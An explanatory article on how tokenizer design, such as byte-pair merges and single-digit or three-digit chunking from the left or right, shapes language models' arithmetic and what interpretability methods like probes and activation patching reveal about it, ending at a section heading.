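# How tokenization affects which language model abilities can be explained mechanistically

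## What is a tokenizer, and what does it mean to explain a model's mechanism?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, and gives the model a list of their index numbers instead of the letters and digits themselves. A common word such as "the" is usually a single token, while a rare surname may take four or five. The model then runs once from input to output, which is called a forward pass, and produces exactly one new token. This token is added to the text before the next pass.

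Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain how these networks reach their outputs. Researchers look for the parts of a trained model that do a given job and try to work out the procedure those parts carry out together. Almost everything they examine sits at some token's position in the text, so the tokenizer affects what they can find. For example, a model that receives 347 as one token faces a different problem when adding than a model that receives 3, 4 and 7 as separate tokens, and any explanation of how they add has to account for that difference.

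### Building a vocabulary by merging

Developers usually choose a vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression method from 1994 that language researchers adopted in 2016. As described in *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), BPE starts with single characters (strictly, the 256 possible bytes). It counts every adjacent pair of symbols in a large body of text, adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and replaces that pair with the new token wherever it occurs. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers fixed in advance. The vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 248,077 entries, according to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026).

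The procedure is easy to run by hand when the whole text is 1945 1945 1945 1946 1999 2046 and no merge may cross a space.

1. The pair 1, 9 occurs five times, more than any other, and becomes the token 19.
2. The pair 19, 4 now leads with four occurrences and becomes the token 194.
3. The pair 194, 5 occurs three times and becomes the token 1945.

With dots marking token boundaries, the text is now 1945, 1945, 1945, 194·6, 19·9·9, 2·0·4·6. These four-digit numbers take between one and four tokens each. The tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to new text, so it splits 1947 into 194·7. It splits 945 into three separate digits, even though 1945 is a single token.

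The procedure takes no account of place value, and OpenAI relied on it entirely to tokenize numbers in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Singh and Strouse checked every three-digit string against GPT-3's vocabulary. Nearly all multiples of ten had a token, but they found no other clear pattern in which strings were missing. In their example, 710 has a token and 711 does not. GPT-2's vocabulary has a token for each year from 1930 to 2020, presumably because web pages often mention those years. GPT-2 splits longer numbers in different places even when they are consecutive. For example, it splits 2249 into 2 and 249, 2250 into 22 and 50, and 2251 into 225 and 1.

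### Splitting rules and what they do to digits

Developers can prevent this by using a fixed rule to split the text into pieces before any merging happens. BPE then works inside each piece, so no merge can cross a boundary between pieces, as *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, explains. Splitting first is now standard. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists DeepSeek-3.2, gpt-oss, Llama 4, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 among the models that do it with a regular expression, a compact pattern for matching text. There are exceptions, such as SuperBPE, a variant that starts merging across these boundaries once the vocabulary has passed a chosen size. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) compares SuperBPE with ordinary BPE.

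A few characters of that pattern largely determine how a tokenizer splits numbers. The source file *llama vocab*, part of an open program for running language models called llama.cpp, contains the patterns of several dozen tokenizers. GPT-2's pattern includes `\p{N}+`, which matches a run of digits of any length, so a number stays in one piece at this stage and the merges determine its final tokens. Qwen3.5's includes `\p{N}`, which matches exactly one digit, so no merge can join two digits. Llama 4's, from Meta, includes `\p{N}{1,3}`, which matches one to three digits. Matching runs from left to right and takes as many digits as allowed, so a long number is split into groups of three from the left, with any shorter group at the end. The pattern for Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, also requires the number of digits remaining after each group to be a multiple of three, which puts any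 shorter group at the front.

Four digits are enough to tell all four schemes apart, as the column for 2250 shows:

| Scheme | 2249 | 2250 | 2251 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges alone (GPT-2) | 2·249 | 22·50 | 225·1 |
| Threes from the left | 224·9 | 225·0 | 225·1 |
| Threes from the right | 2·249 | 2·250 | 2·251 |
| Digit by digit | 2·2·4·9 | 2·2·5·0 | 2·2·5·1 |

Of the three regular schemes, digit-by-digit tokenization uses the most tokens on longer numbers. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 31415926535, which GPT-4o and Llama 3 split from the left into four tokens, 314·159·265·35. Splitting from the right also gives four, 31·415·926·535, while splitting digit by digit gives eleven. Zhou and colleagues compare the choice to one between counting in base 10 and counting in base 1,000, which is roughly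 right. With the shorter sequences, the model has to learn more number tokens, because there are 1,110 strings of one to three digits and only ten single digits.

Counting from the right has the separate advantage that a chunk's place value doesn't depend on the length of the number. It splits 1234567 into 1·234·567, so the last chunk always holds the hundreds, tens and ones, and the chunk before it always holds thousands. From the left, the chunk 123 stands for 1,230,000 in 1234567 and for 12,300,000 in 12345678, so its value is unclear until the length of the number is known. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) say they count from the right in Trinity, an open model family, for this reason and because models add more accurately that way. Their first pattern for doing so took minutes on documents with very long digit strings, so they replaced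 it with a three-stage procedure that makes the same cuts on any run of up to 510 digits.

However, a splitting rule only sets an upper limit on token length. *TokEval* describes two tokenizers whose rules allow tokens of several digits, but the only digit tokens in their vocabularies are the ten single digits. Knowing what a model receives therefore requires both the rule and the vocabulary.

### Which open models use which scheme

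Open models are those whose weights anyone can download, and nearly all mechanistic work on numbers uses them. These releases fall under the three regular schemes:

| Scheme | 1234567 becomes | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Digit by digit | 1·2·3·4·5·6·7 | Qwen3.8 (Alibaba), Mistral models with the Tekken tokenizer, Gemma 2 (Google), Grok 2 (xAI) |
| Threes from the left | 123·456·7 | Llama 4 (Meta), gpt-oss (OpenAI), DeepSeek-V3, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, GLM-4 (Zhipu), Phi-4 (Microsoft), Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) |
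| Threes from the right | 1·234·567 | Trinity Large (Arcee), Tiny Aya (Cohere) |

The placement of Mistral, Grok 2, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4 and Tiny Aya follows from the rules in *llama vocab*. Consistent with these rules, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that every number from 0 to 999 is a single token in DeepSeek-V3, as in Llama 3. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* gives the grouping for Qwen3.8 and MiniMax, *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) gives it for gpt-oss, and *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) gives it for Phi-4. The placement of Olmo 3 is slightly less certain, because *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) finds that it splits numbers "mainly" into groups of three digits.

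*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that a Gemma model uses two tokens for 99 and three for 100, which is consistent with one token per digit, while Llama 3 uses one token for each number. But the code for Gemma 4 in *llama vocab* has no digit rule. How Gemma 4 splits numbers therefore depends on which merges its vocabulary contains, so the rule alone does not determine its place in the table.

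Developers change tokenizers between versions, so a result about how Llama or DeepSeek handles digits needs to specify the version. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* reports that the first two versions of Llama split numbers into single digits, as does DeepSeek-V2, while Llama 3 uses groups of three. DeepSeek-V3 has since switched to groups of three as well. In 2024, Singh and Strouse still listed the first OLMo as using learned merges to split numbers.

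It is harder to tell how closed models split numbers into tokens. Singh and Strouse put Anthropic's Claude 2.1 with the models that relied on merges alone, and Hugging Face later repeated a rumour that Claude groups digits from the right. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) provides better evidence, from a September 2026 test that sent digit strings of growing length to Anthropic's token-counting service for two current Claude models. The count rose at the first digit, the fourth, the seventh, and so on to the fortieth. This fits groups of three, which the paper takes to run from the left. But the direction can't be determined from the counts, because *k* digits make *k*/3 tokens, rounded up, whichever end the grouping starts from. Anthropic also describes the counts as estimates.

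### One sum, two sets of tokens

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, use a sum that is small enough to follow all the way through a model: 347 + 231 = 578. Leaving spaces aside, it becomes

- with multi-digit tokenization: [347] [+] [231] [=], and the model must produce [578];
- with single-digit tokenization: [3] [4] [7] [+] [2] [3] [1] [=], and the model must produce [5], then [7], then [8].

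The multi-digit model receives four tokens and answers in one forward pass. The single-digit model receives eight tokens and needs three passes, each of which can use the digits already written. Baeumel and colleagues call these two regimes holistic and fragmented. Chunk direction matters only for numbers with four or more digits, since shorter numbers fit in a single chunk. Spaces in real prompts can also add tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* reports that Qwen2.5, for instance, keeps a separate token for the space before a number.

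Sums like this are the usual test case because they have exact answers, so nobody has to judge whether 577 was a reasonable reply. A researcher can also change one digit and know exactly how the answer should change. For example, replacing 231 with 232 should change only the last digit of the answer, and replacing it with 241 should change only the middle one. Few questions in ordinary language allow this, since changing one word in a request for advice may change many things about the right answer. There are also a million pairs of numbers below 1,000, which is enough to supply plenty of test prompts.

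### What happens in a forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the parts of a transformer that matter here are few. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each input token. That vector is the starting point of a residual stream, the running total at that token's position. The model's layers then add to it one after another. If *x* is the stream at one position before a layer, then after the layer it is

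*x* + *a* + *m*,

where *a* is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and *m* that of its MLP. Because layers only add, something that an early layer wrote remains available to later ones unless another contribution cancels it.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then copies in a weighted mixture of their information. In the sum, a head at the equals sign might put most of its weight on the token 231 and copy information about that number. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, a simple kind of neural network, transform the information within a single position. Once the stream at the equals sign contains information about both 347 and 231, an MLP layer could add a vector that favours answers ending in 8.

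After the last layer, the model compares the stream at the final position with a stored vector for every entry in the vocabulary. This gives each entry a score, called its logit, and the model turns the scores into probabilities. If the model gets the answer right, the top entry is 578 in a multi-digit model and 5 in a single-digit one.

In this sketch, the tokenizer affects where a model can store information about a number. The number 347 has one residual stream under multi-digit tokenization and three under single-digit tokenization.

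### Circuits, probes and activation patching

A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. One well-studied circuit continues repeated text. Suppose a prompt contains the nonsense words "zorb flim" and later "zorb" again, and each word is one token. Two attention heads in different layers are enough to produce "flim". The earlier head records at each position which token came just before it. The later head, working at the second "zorb", finds the position marked "zorb came before" and copies the token there. Calling these two heads the circuit implies that the model would still continue the repetition if one disabled most of its other components, a claim that tests could show to be false.

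The easier way to find out what a component carries is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property off a model's internal activations. Baeumel and colleagues trained a separate probe for each digit of the sum at each layer, using the residual stream at the equals sign. One probe, for example, had to identify the middle digit of the answer as 7 from the residual stream alone. If a probe succeeds on sums it did not train on, the information is present at that place in a form that a simple calculation can extract.

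A probe can find information in the residual stream that the model doesn't use. Suppose a user asks whether 347 is greater than 300. A probe may well be able to read from the stream that 347 is odd, because the token determines that, but this wouldn't explain the answer, since the comparison doesn't depend on oddness. A probe can also learn a pattern that comes only from its training labels. If a thousand number tokens have linearly independent vectors, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of them, even a random one. This is why the test on unseen numbers matters, but even a probe that passes it may be reading information that nothing downstream depends on.

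Activation patching addresses that question by changing the model's activations during a run. A researcher runs the model on 347 + 241 =, whose answer is 588, and saves its internal activations. The researcher then runs it on 347 + 231 =, but at one chosen layer overwrites the stream at the position of 231 with the saved vector from the position of 241. If the model now answers 588 instead of 578, later layers must have used information from that vector, because nothing else changed. The swap assumes that the second number sits at the same position in both prompts, which is a restriction once numbers take several tokens. Activation patching is also called an interchange intervention.

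The result is usually a matter of degree. Let *D* be the logit of 588 minus the logit of 578. A common measure of the patch's effect is

(*D* patched − *D* original) / (*D* source − *D* original),

where "source" is the run that supplied the vector. It equals 0 when the patch does nothing and 1 when it has the full effect of changing the prompt. By repeating the patch at every layer and position, a researcher can map where the information about the second number sits and at which layer it moves to the equals sign.

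The same technique can show whether the model uses the oddness of 347 when comparing it with 300. A researcher could replace only the part of the activation that the probe uses to tell odd from even, using the same part from a run on 346. If the model's comparison doesn't change, the model didn't use that information to make it. If the user had instead asked whether 347 is odd, the replacement should flip the answer.

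Patching also has weaknesses. A null result may only mean that the information had already moved elsewhere in the network, or that another path carries a copy. Overwriting an activation can also put the network into a state that no real prompt produces, where its behaviour may differ from its behaviour on real prompts. A successful patch shows where information is, but not what the model computes from it. To explain the computation, a researcher has to propose a specific procedure and derive what each intervention should do. For example, if a model works out the last digit of a sum separately from the others, then replacing only its representation of the 1 in 231 with that of a 2 should change the answer from 578 to 579. An error in the hundreds digit would be evidence against the proposed procedure.

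## How does the tokenizer change the arithmetic a model has to learn?

Adding two long numbers on paper means adding one column of digits at a time and carrying into the next column. For a language model, the width of a column depends on the tokenizer. With single-digit tokenization, a column holds one digit from each number. With chunks of three digits, it holds a value between 0 and 999 from each number, so a long sum has fewer columns but each one is harder.

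### Chunks as digits in a larger base

*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows how addition changes when a tokenizer cuts numbers into chunks of *c* digits, counting from the right. Each chunk corresponds to one digit in base 10^c, so a correct sum in base 10 becomes a correct sum in base 10^c. The paper's example is 44505 + 9416 = 53921. In chunks of three, separated here by dots, it becomes 44·505 + 9·416 = 53·921, a sum of two-digit numbers in base 1,000.

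The rule for a single column is the same in every base. Let *A* and *B* be the two chunks in the column and *k* the carry from the right, which is 0 or 1. The answer's chunk is

(*A* + *B* + *k*) mod 10^c,

where "mod" means the remainder after dividing. The column passes a carry to the left if *A* + *B* + *k* is at least 10^c. In the example, 505 + 416 is 921, which is below 1,000, so the next column is simply 44 + 9 = 53.

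The number of addition cases grows quickly with the base. Single digits form 100 pairs, or 200 cases once the carry is included, few enough for a child to memorise. Three-digit chunks form a million pairs, or two million cases with the carry.

| Chunk size | Base | Cases per column | Columns in a nine-digit number | Columns that pass a carry straight through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 10 | 200 | 9 | 1 in 10 |
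| 2 digits | 100 | 20,000 | 5 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 digits | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |

The last column of the table shows an advantage of large chunks. In addition, a place passes on a carry from its right only when its two chunks add up to exactly one less than the base, as 4 and 5 do in base 10. With random digits, this is common in base 10 and rare in base 1,000. It matters because models normally write the highest places first, before the places where the carries start. For example, 347 + 652 is 999, but 348 + 652 is 1000, so changing the last digit of one number changes the first digit of the answer.

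In real vocabularies, 5, 05 and 005 are separate tokens with the same value, so the model has to learn from its training text that they are equal.

Feng and colleagues use the equivalence to leave the tokenizer out of their proofs. One proof shows that, for any fixed chunk size, some transformer of fixed depth and width can add numbers of any length, as long as the precision of its internal values grows with the logarithm of the input length. So chunk size does not determine whether a transformer can add at all. But the proof only establishes that suitable weights exist, and training may not produce them.

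Zhou and colleagues trained models with the architecture of Pythia, an open family of research models, from random weights on synthetic arithmetic problems in base 10, 100 and 1,000. The models had between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and the training sets ranged from 8,192 to 524,288 examples. Models consistently needed less data to reach a given performance in base 10, and increasing model size did not close the gap. For multiplication, the advantage of base 10 grew with more data.

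They attribute this to frequency, since each of the ten digits appears at least ten times as often in training as a typical token in the larger bases. A rough count supports this. Numbers of up to ten digits have at most four columns in base 1,000, so the smallest training set contains at most about 33,000 columns. At least 96 percent of the million possible pairs of base-1,000 digits never appear in it, while every pair of single digits appears many times.

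When Zhou and colleagues started from Pythia's pretrained weights instead, the three bases performed about equally well. Pythia had already seen multi-digit tokens in pretraining, which gave it an advantage in the larger bases. This suggests that the main drawback of large chunks is that they require more training data, which a developer with trillions of tokens of text may have.

These models' mistakes also involved whole tokens. None had trained on numbers longer than ten digits. Given 83186863480 + 3, a fine-tuned base-10 model dropped the eleventh digit and added 3 to the rest, which gave 8318686351. A base-100 model made the same mistake with 73476644303 + 3, but dropped two digits because its last token contained two.

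### Chunks that line up and chunks that don't

The equivalence with base 1,000 holds only if the tokenizer counts from the right, and many current tokenizers count from the left. The sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 shows what goes wrong:

| | Cut from the left | Cut from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830·208·0 | 8·302·080 |
| Second number | 352·945·6 | 3·529·456 |
| Answer | 118·315·36 | 11·831·536 |

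When the tokenizer splits the numbers from the right, each chunk of the answer is the sum of the matching chunks in the two numbers being added: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11.

When the tokenizer cuts numbers from the left, the column sums are 1182, 1153 and 6. Carrying the extra thousand from the middle column gives 1183, 153 and 6, which join to give the correct answer, 11831536. But the tokenizer cuts that answer into 118, 315 and 36, so to produce 315, the model has to join the last digit of one column to the first two digits of the next. Every boundary has shifted by one place because the answer has eight digits and the two numbers being added have seven.

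The shift disappears when the answer has no more digits than the numbers being added. For example, 8302080 + 1529456 = 9831536 becomes 830·208·0 + 152·945·6 = 983·153·6, and each chunk of the answer again lines up with the chunks in the same position in the two numbers. A model whose tokenizer groups digits from the left therefore needs a procedure for each case, and it has to determine which one applies before writing the first token of the answer.

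Engineers run into the same problem when they connect other software to such a model. *IGC* (2025) describes a calculator module built into Llama 3.1 8B, whose tokenizer splits numbers into groups of digits starting from the left. Before it can calculate, the module has to find where each number ends and shift its digits into place. This step would be unnecessary if the tokenizer split numbers from the right.

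### What commas did for GPT-3.5

Singh and Strouse tested whether alignment matters, using OpenAI models from 2023 that are now outdated. OpenAI's interface accepted text but not tokens, so they used commas to control the chunks, writing 8302080 as 8,302,080. No token combined digits with a comma, so the number had to split into 8, 302 and 080. The test had 90 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, each preceded by eight solved examples. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 percent.

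Commas could help for other reasons. Large numbers in ordinary text often have them, so the models may have had more training on that format. Singh and Strouse tried spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs as separators, and GPT-3.5 did about as well with these as with commas. Separators could also help by adding tokens, which gives a model more forward passes before it finishes the answer. But adding spaces around the plus and equals signs didn't recover the lost accuracy, and neither did placing separators at the left-cut boundaries, as in 830,208,0. GPT-3.5 often did worse with that last format, and sometimes added zeros to the end of the number.

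A later experiment avoids both problems. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, used an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, so they could supply the tokens directly. They tested ten-digit numbers such as 8492079913, which split into four tokens whether cut from the left (849·207·991·3) or from the right (8·492·079·913), so moving the boundaries changed neither the text nor the number of tokens. Cutting from the right raised accuracy on addition and subtraction from 36.5 to 70.2 percent without retraining, even though the model had learned from left-cut numbers.

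GPT-3.5's errors were very regular. On a larger set of 1,300 addition problems, Singh and Strouse compared problems whose answer had as many digits as one of the two numbers with problems whose answer had more digits than either. When the numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5 got 94 percent of the first group right and only 8.25 percent of the second. In nearly all of the failures, it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong.

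That fourth digit is the first digit of the second token. In the example above it is the 3 of 315, which comes from the end of the first column plus a carry. GPT-3.5's errors in this digit varied widely in size, and off-by-one errors were only slightly more common. A lost carry does not explain this, because it would always make the digit one too low. Singh and Strouse take the regularity of the error pattern as a sign of a systematic procedure, but they had no access to GPT-3.5's activations and could not identify it.

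GPT-3.5 could evidently cope with one misaligned input, but it failed when the answer lined up with neither number. The 900 sums in the first group cover nine combinations of lengths. In six of these, the two numbers have different lengths, so their left-cut chunks don't line up with each other. GPT-3.5 still missed only 56 of the 900 sums.

Most of the other errors look like ordinary addition in base 1,000 with a faulty carry. Leaving aside the fourth-digit failures, GPT-3.5 made 81 errors with and without commas. In 75 of them, the last digit of an output token, where a carry from the next chunk would arrive, was off by one. The number of carries a person would need for the sum made no clear difference to accuracy.

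GPT-3.5 could also correct the alignment itself. When the solved examples led it to copy out the addition problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. Putting commas only in the answer helped much less. So the model could convert between the two formats when it had extra tokens to do it in, but it did not do so within the forward passes that produced the answer.

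The gap was smaller in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and larger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume was a smaller model. Buckley (2024) repeated the test on more models, giving each 300 random sums. Adding commas raised accuracy by 46.7 percentage points for GPT-3.5, 30 for Llama 3 70B and only 4.3 for GPT-4o, which already scored 94 percent without them.

In Buckley's test, GPT-3.5 scored 50.3 percent without commas, which fits the earlier error pattern well. He drew numbers between one million and one billion. If he drew them uniformly, nearly all had nine digits and about half of the sums had ten. A model that failed only when the answer had more digits than either number would score about 50 percent.

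### Separating what a model reads from what it writes

In normal training, one tokenizer handles both the question and the answer, so it is hard to tell whether a tokenizer matters because of what the model reads or because of what it has to write. Baeumel and colleagues separated the two by training small transformers from scratch on sums of numbers up to 999. They chose single-digit or multi-digit tokens independently for the question and the answer, which makes four designs.

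They expected the answer side to matter more because of how training works. Training tries to reduce the loss, a penalty that grows as the model's probability for the correct token falls. Suppose the right answer is 578 and the model favours 579. If the model outputs one digit per token, it gets three losses, and only the one for the last digit is large. If 578 is a single token, the model gets one loss, which doesn't show which digit was wrong. A random guess is equally likely to be right either way, since (1/10)³ = 1/1,000, but single-digit output splits the problem into three steps, each with its own correction.

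The models were very small, with four layers and about 3.4 million parameters. They shared a vocabulary of 1,003 tokens: the numbers 0 to 999, the plus and equals signs, and a padding token. Only the tokens after the equals sign counted towards the loss. Baeumel and colleagues also reversed all the numbers, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. The first digit is then the ones digit, which doesn't depend on a carry. The researchers trained 720 models, using ten random starting points for each design and training setting.

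These are the average accuracies, in percent, of the five best checkpoints (saved versions of a model) for each design, on 500 sums that were not in the training data:

| Question | Answer | Whole answer correct | Hundreds | Tens | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-digit | Single-digit | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Multi-digit | Single-digit | 98.6 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Single-digit | Multi-digit | 98.9 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
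| Multi-digit | Multi-digit | 85.3 | 96.4 | 92.2 | 85.7 |

Switching either side of the bottom row to single digits brings accuracy to about 99 percent, so these figures alone don't show that the answer side matters more. The stronger evidence is how reliably the models learned. With the training settings held fixed, models that wrote single digits learned quickly from nearly every starting point, while models that wrote multi-digit tokens learned unreliably. This was true whichever tokens the models read. The table doesn't show this difference because it includes only the best checkpoints.

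The models in the bottom row got the ones digit wrong more often than any other digit, even though it is the easiest on paper because it never needs a carry. Their wrong answers usually had the right hundreds digit, so they were often roughly the right size.

### What a model has computed at the equals sign

Baeumel and colleagues use the same four designs to study how much of the answer a model has computed before it writes anything. Their minimal computation hypothesis is that, at each position, a model computes what the loss there requires and is under no direct pressure to compute more. A model that writes 578 as one token needs all three digits at the equals sign, while one that writes the digits separately needs only the first digit there and can leave the others for later passes.

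They tested this with linear probes at the equals sign, where chance accuracy was about 10 percent. In models with single-digit output, the probes could decode the ones digit, which these models write first, but were mostly near chance on the other two digits at every layer. In models with multi-digit output, the probes could decode all three digits by the last layer. How the question was tokenized made little difference.

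Probing has some weaknesses. In models that read multi-digit tokens but wrote single digits, a more flexible probe with a small hidden layer detected the tens and hundreds digits above chance in the middle layers. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that this probe was partly doing the addition itself, since the signal disappeared by the last layer. Another type of probe, designed to detect digits arranged in a circle, failed on models that used multi-digit tokens throughout, although these models answered most sums correctly. A failed probe can therefore mean that a digit is stored in an unexpected form.

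Reversing the numbers had also made the test unusually easy for the hypothesis to pass, because no digit depended on a later one. Baeumel and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with numbers in their normal order. In 347 + 261 = 608, the first digit is 6 rather than 5 because the tens column carries. The loss at the equals sign still depends only on the prediction of the hundreds digit, but the model has to work out something about the tens to get that digit right.

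The two designs with single-digit output still solved the task, and the later digits became partly readable. These are the probe accuracies at the last layer, in percent:

| Tokens in the question | Second digit, reversed order | Second digit, normal order | Third digit, reversed order | Third digit, normal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-digit | 11 | 29 | 10 | 13 |
| Multi-digit | 12 | 69 | 18 | 56 |

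The second digit is easier to read than the third, as expected if the models need it for carries. A carry from the tens column always affects the hundreds digit, but a carry from the ones column affects it only if it passes through the tens. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the loss rewards only the current digit, and that models compute parts of later digits when the current one depends on them.

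Suppose a probe could detect only whether the tens column carries. With evenly distributed digits, its best guess for the answer's tens digit would be 0 if there is a carry and 9 if there isn't, and it would be right 19 percent of the time. The measured accuracies of 29 and 69 percent are both higher. These results are still compatible with the hypothesis, since a natural way to find the carry is to add the two tens digits, and their sum also largely determines the answer's tens digit. But "minimal" can't mean that the model keeps only the single bit it needs.

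The gap between 29 and 69 percent is harder to explain if how the answer is tokenized determines the model's internals, because both designs write single digits and differ only in the tokens they read. One possible reason for the gap is that a multi-digit token supplies all three digits of a number in one vector, so a model that extracts one digit may easily carry over the others too. Baeumel and colleagues did not test this. In the normal digit order, which real models use, the tokens in the question clearly affect how much a probe can read.

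### One token means one pass

*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) introduces BitTokens, an encoding that represents any number as one token, whatever its length. The token's vector contains the 64 bits that computers use to store decimal numbers: one for the sign, 11 for the size and 52 for the digits. It also contains the bits of the number's reciprocal, which helps with division. To write a number, the model predicts all the bits of the answer at once. The results are more mixed than one might expect if large output tokens are harder to learn.

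Kreitner and colleagues compared BitTokens with ordinary tokens in models with six layers and 117 million parameters, training a separate model for each task. Their score is roughly the share of 15 significant digits that the model gets right before its first error:

| Task | BitTokens | Single-digit | Up to three digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Multiplication | 0.985 | 0.964 | 0.564 |
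| Division | 0.995 | 0.773 | 0.564 |
| Mean of two to five numbers | 0.534 | 0.965 | 0.976 |

BitTokens did well on everything except the mean, where both ordinary schemes did much better. Kreitner and colleagues think this is because a model that writes several tokens gets several forward passes. A model with *L* layers that writes *T* tokens has *L* × *T* layers of computation. A six-layer model that writes a 15-digit answer one digit at a time has 90 layers, while one using BitTokens has six.

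The digits already written can also serve as a scratchpad. The mean of 52, 37 and 45, for example, is 134 divided by 3. The first digit of the answer is 4, worth 40, and 3 × 40 accounts for 120 of the 134. That leaves 14, so the next digit is also 4, which leaves 2, and the first decimal digit is 6. At each step the model needs only the remainder, which it can work out from the question and the digits it has written so far. A BitTokens model can't do this because it has to produce all the digits together.

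These extra layers are less useful than 90 consecutive layers would be. A later pass can read activations from earlier positions, but each layer can read only what the layer below it produced at those positions. A finished result can return to the first layer only as a written digit, which carries very little information.

The explanation is plausible, but Kreitner and colleagues have only indirect evidence for it. They did not, for example, test whether giving BitTokens extra passes before the answer would help. BitTokens handled lists such as 5231.41, 5231.67 and 5231.92, where only the last few digits need averaging, but failed on lists such as 0.0041, 52.31 and 8417.9, where every digit matters. Its progress in training also stopped at a certain level of difficulty. Two other encodings that use one token per number scored even lower on the mean, at 0.444 and 0.060.

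How well a model multiplies depends heavily on the form of the encoding, as well as on the number of passes. Although multiplication is a demanding calculation, BitTokens did it slightly better in one pass than the single-digit model did in many. In a related test, where one model learned several tasks together, switching BitTokens from base 2 to base 10 cut the multiplication score from 0.992 to 0.526.

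In the experiment by Baeumel and colleagues, multi-digit output differs from single-digit output in two ways. The model gets only one pass, and one loss covers the whole answer. BitTokens also gets one pass, but it has a separate loss for every bit, so training indicates which part of the answer was wrong. Since BitTokens learned addition almost perfectly, the trouble that Baeumel and colleagues saw with multi-digit output may come more from the single loss than from the single pass. Varying the two separately could settle this.

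### From small adders to production models

Baeumel and colleagues studied only sums below 1,000, where each number fits in one chunk, so alignment isn't an issue. Their finding that the question's tokens matter little therefore doesn't conflict with the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, who gained 34 points by regrouping digits in the prompt. The experiments also differ in that Baeumel and colleagues let each model learn its own input format from the beginning, while Zheng and colleagues changed the format for a model that had finished training.

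The result is also hard to check in a full-sized model, because a researcher would have to train a new one to vary the input and output tokens separately. Baeumel and colleagues point to indirect evidence such as *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), which found separate circuits for different digit positions in models with multi-digit tokens, but those models both read and write multi-digit tokens.

Production models also go through further training, which may reward a complete solution instead of each token, and many write out intermediate steps before answering. In a benchmark by Kreitner and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 with minimal reasoning answered 76.6 percent of additions and 14.2 percent of multiplications exactly right, using about 21 tokens per problem. With maximal reasoning it reached 98.4 and 97.8 percent, using an average of 3,779 tokens per addition and 8,749 per multiplication. Kreitner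 and colleagues told the model not to use a calculator but could not verify that it complied. Each pass still had to produce one token, but the model could break the problem into easier steps. Baeumel and colleagues leave open how token size affects a model trained to work this way.

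## Does the tokenizer decide how a model represents numbers?

A model with multi-digit tokenization has a separate starting vector, called an embedding, for every number from 0 to 999. These vectors are random before training, so the model has to learn that 347 falls between 346 and 348 and that it ends in the same digit as 237. In trained models, some components of the embeddings, called Fourier features, repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Both the tokenizer and ordinary text can help produce these features.

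### How to find a repeating pattern

Suppose one entry of each embedding is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. Listed from 0 to 999, that entry repeats every two numbers. A Fourier transform finds such patterns by breaking the list into waves and measuring the strength of each one. For *N* = 1,000 embeddings *e*(0) to *e*(999), it is

*F*(ν) = (1/√*N*) Σ *e*(*n*) exp(−2πiν*n*),

where the sum runs over all *n* from 0 to 999. The frequency ν is the number of cycles per step, and it takes the values 0, 1/1000, 2/1000 and so on. A wave's period is 1/ν, so ν = 0.1 picks out whatever repeats every ten numbers. The transform treats each entry of the embedding separately. Adding up the squared sizes of the results gives the power at that frequency, and a spike is a frequency with much more power than its neighbours.

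In trained models, the tallest spikes are at periods 2, 5 and 10, and often at 2.5. We would expect these periods from the last digit, which runs from 0 to 9 over and over. That repeating sequence is not a smooth wave, so it takes several waves to build. Each must complete a whole number of cycles in ten steps, so the only possible periods are 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. The last digit also determines whether a number is even and its remainder after division by 5, but it is unrelated to the remainder after division by 3.

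A wave can also place numbers on a circle. The pair cos(2π*n*/10) and sin(2π*n*/10) puts each whole number at one of ten positions according to its last digit, so 7, 237 and 347 share a position. With a period of 1,000, 347 is next to 348 and opposite 847, so position on that circle roughly indicates size. Several circles with different periods can together identify a number exactly.

### From modular addition to pretrained models

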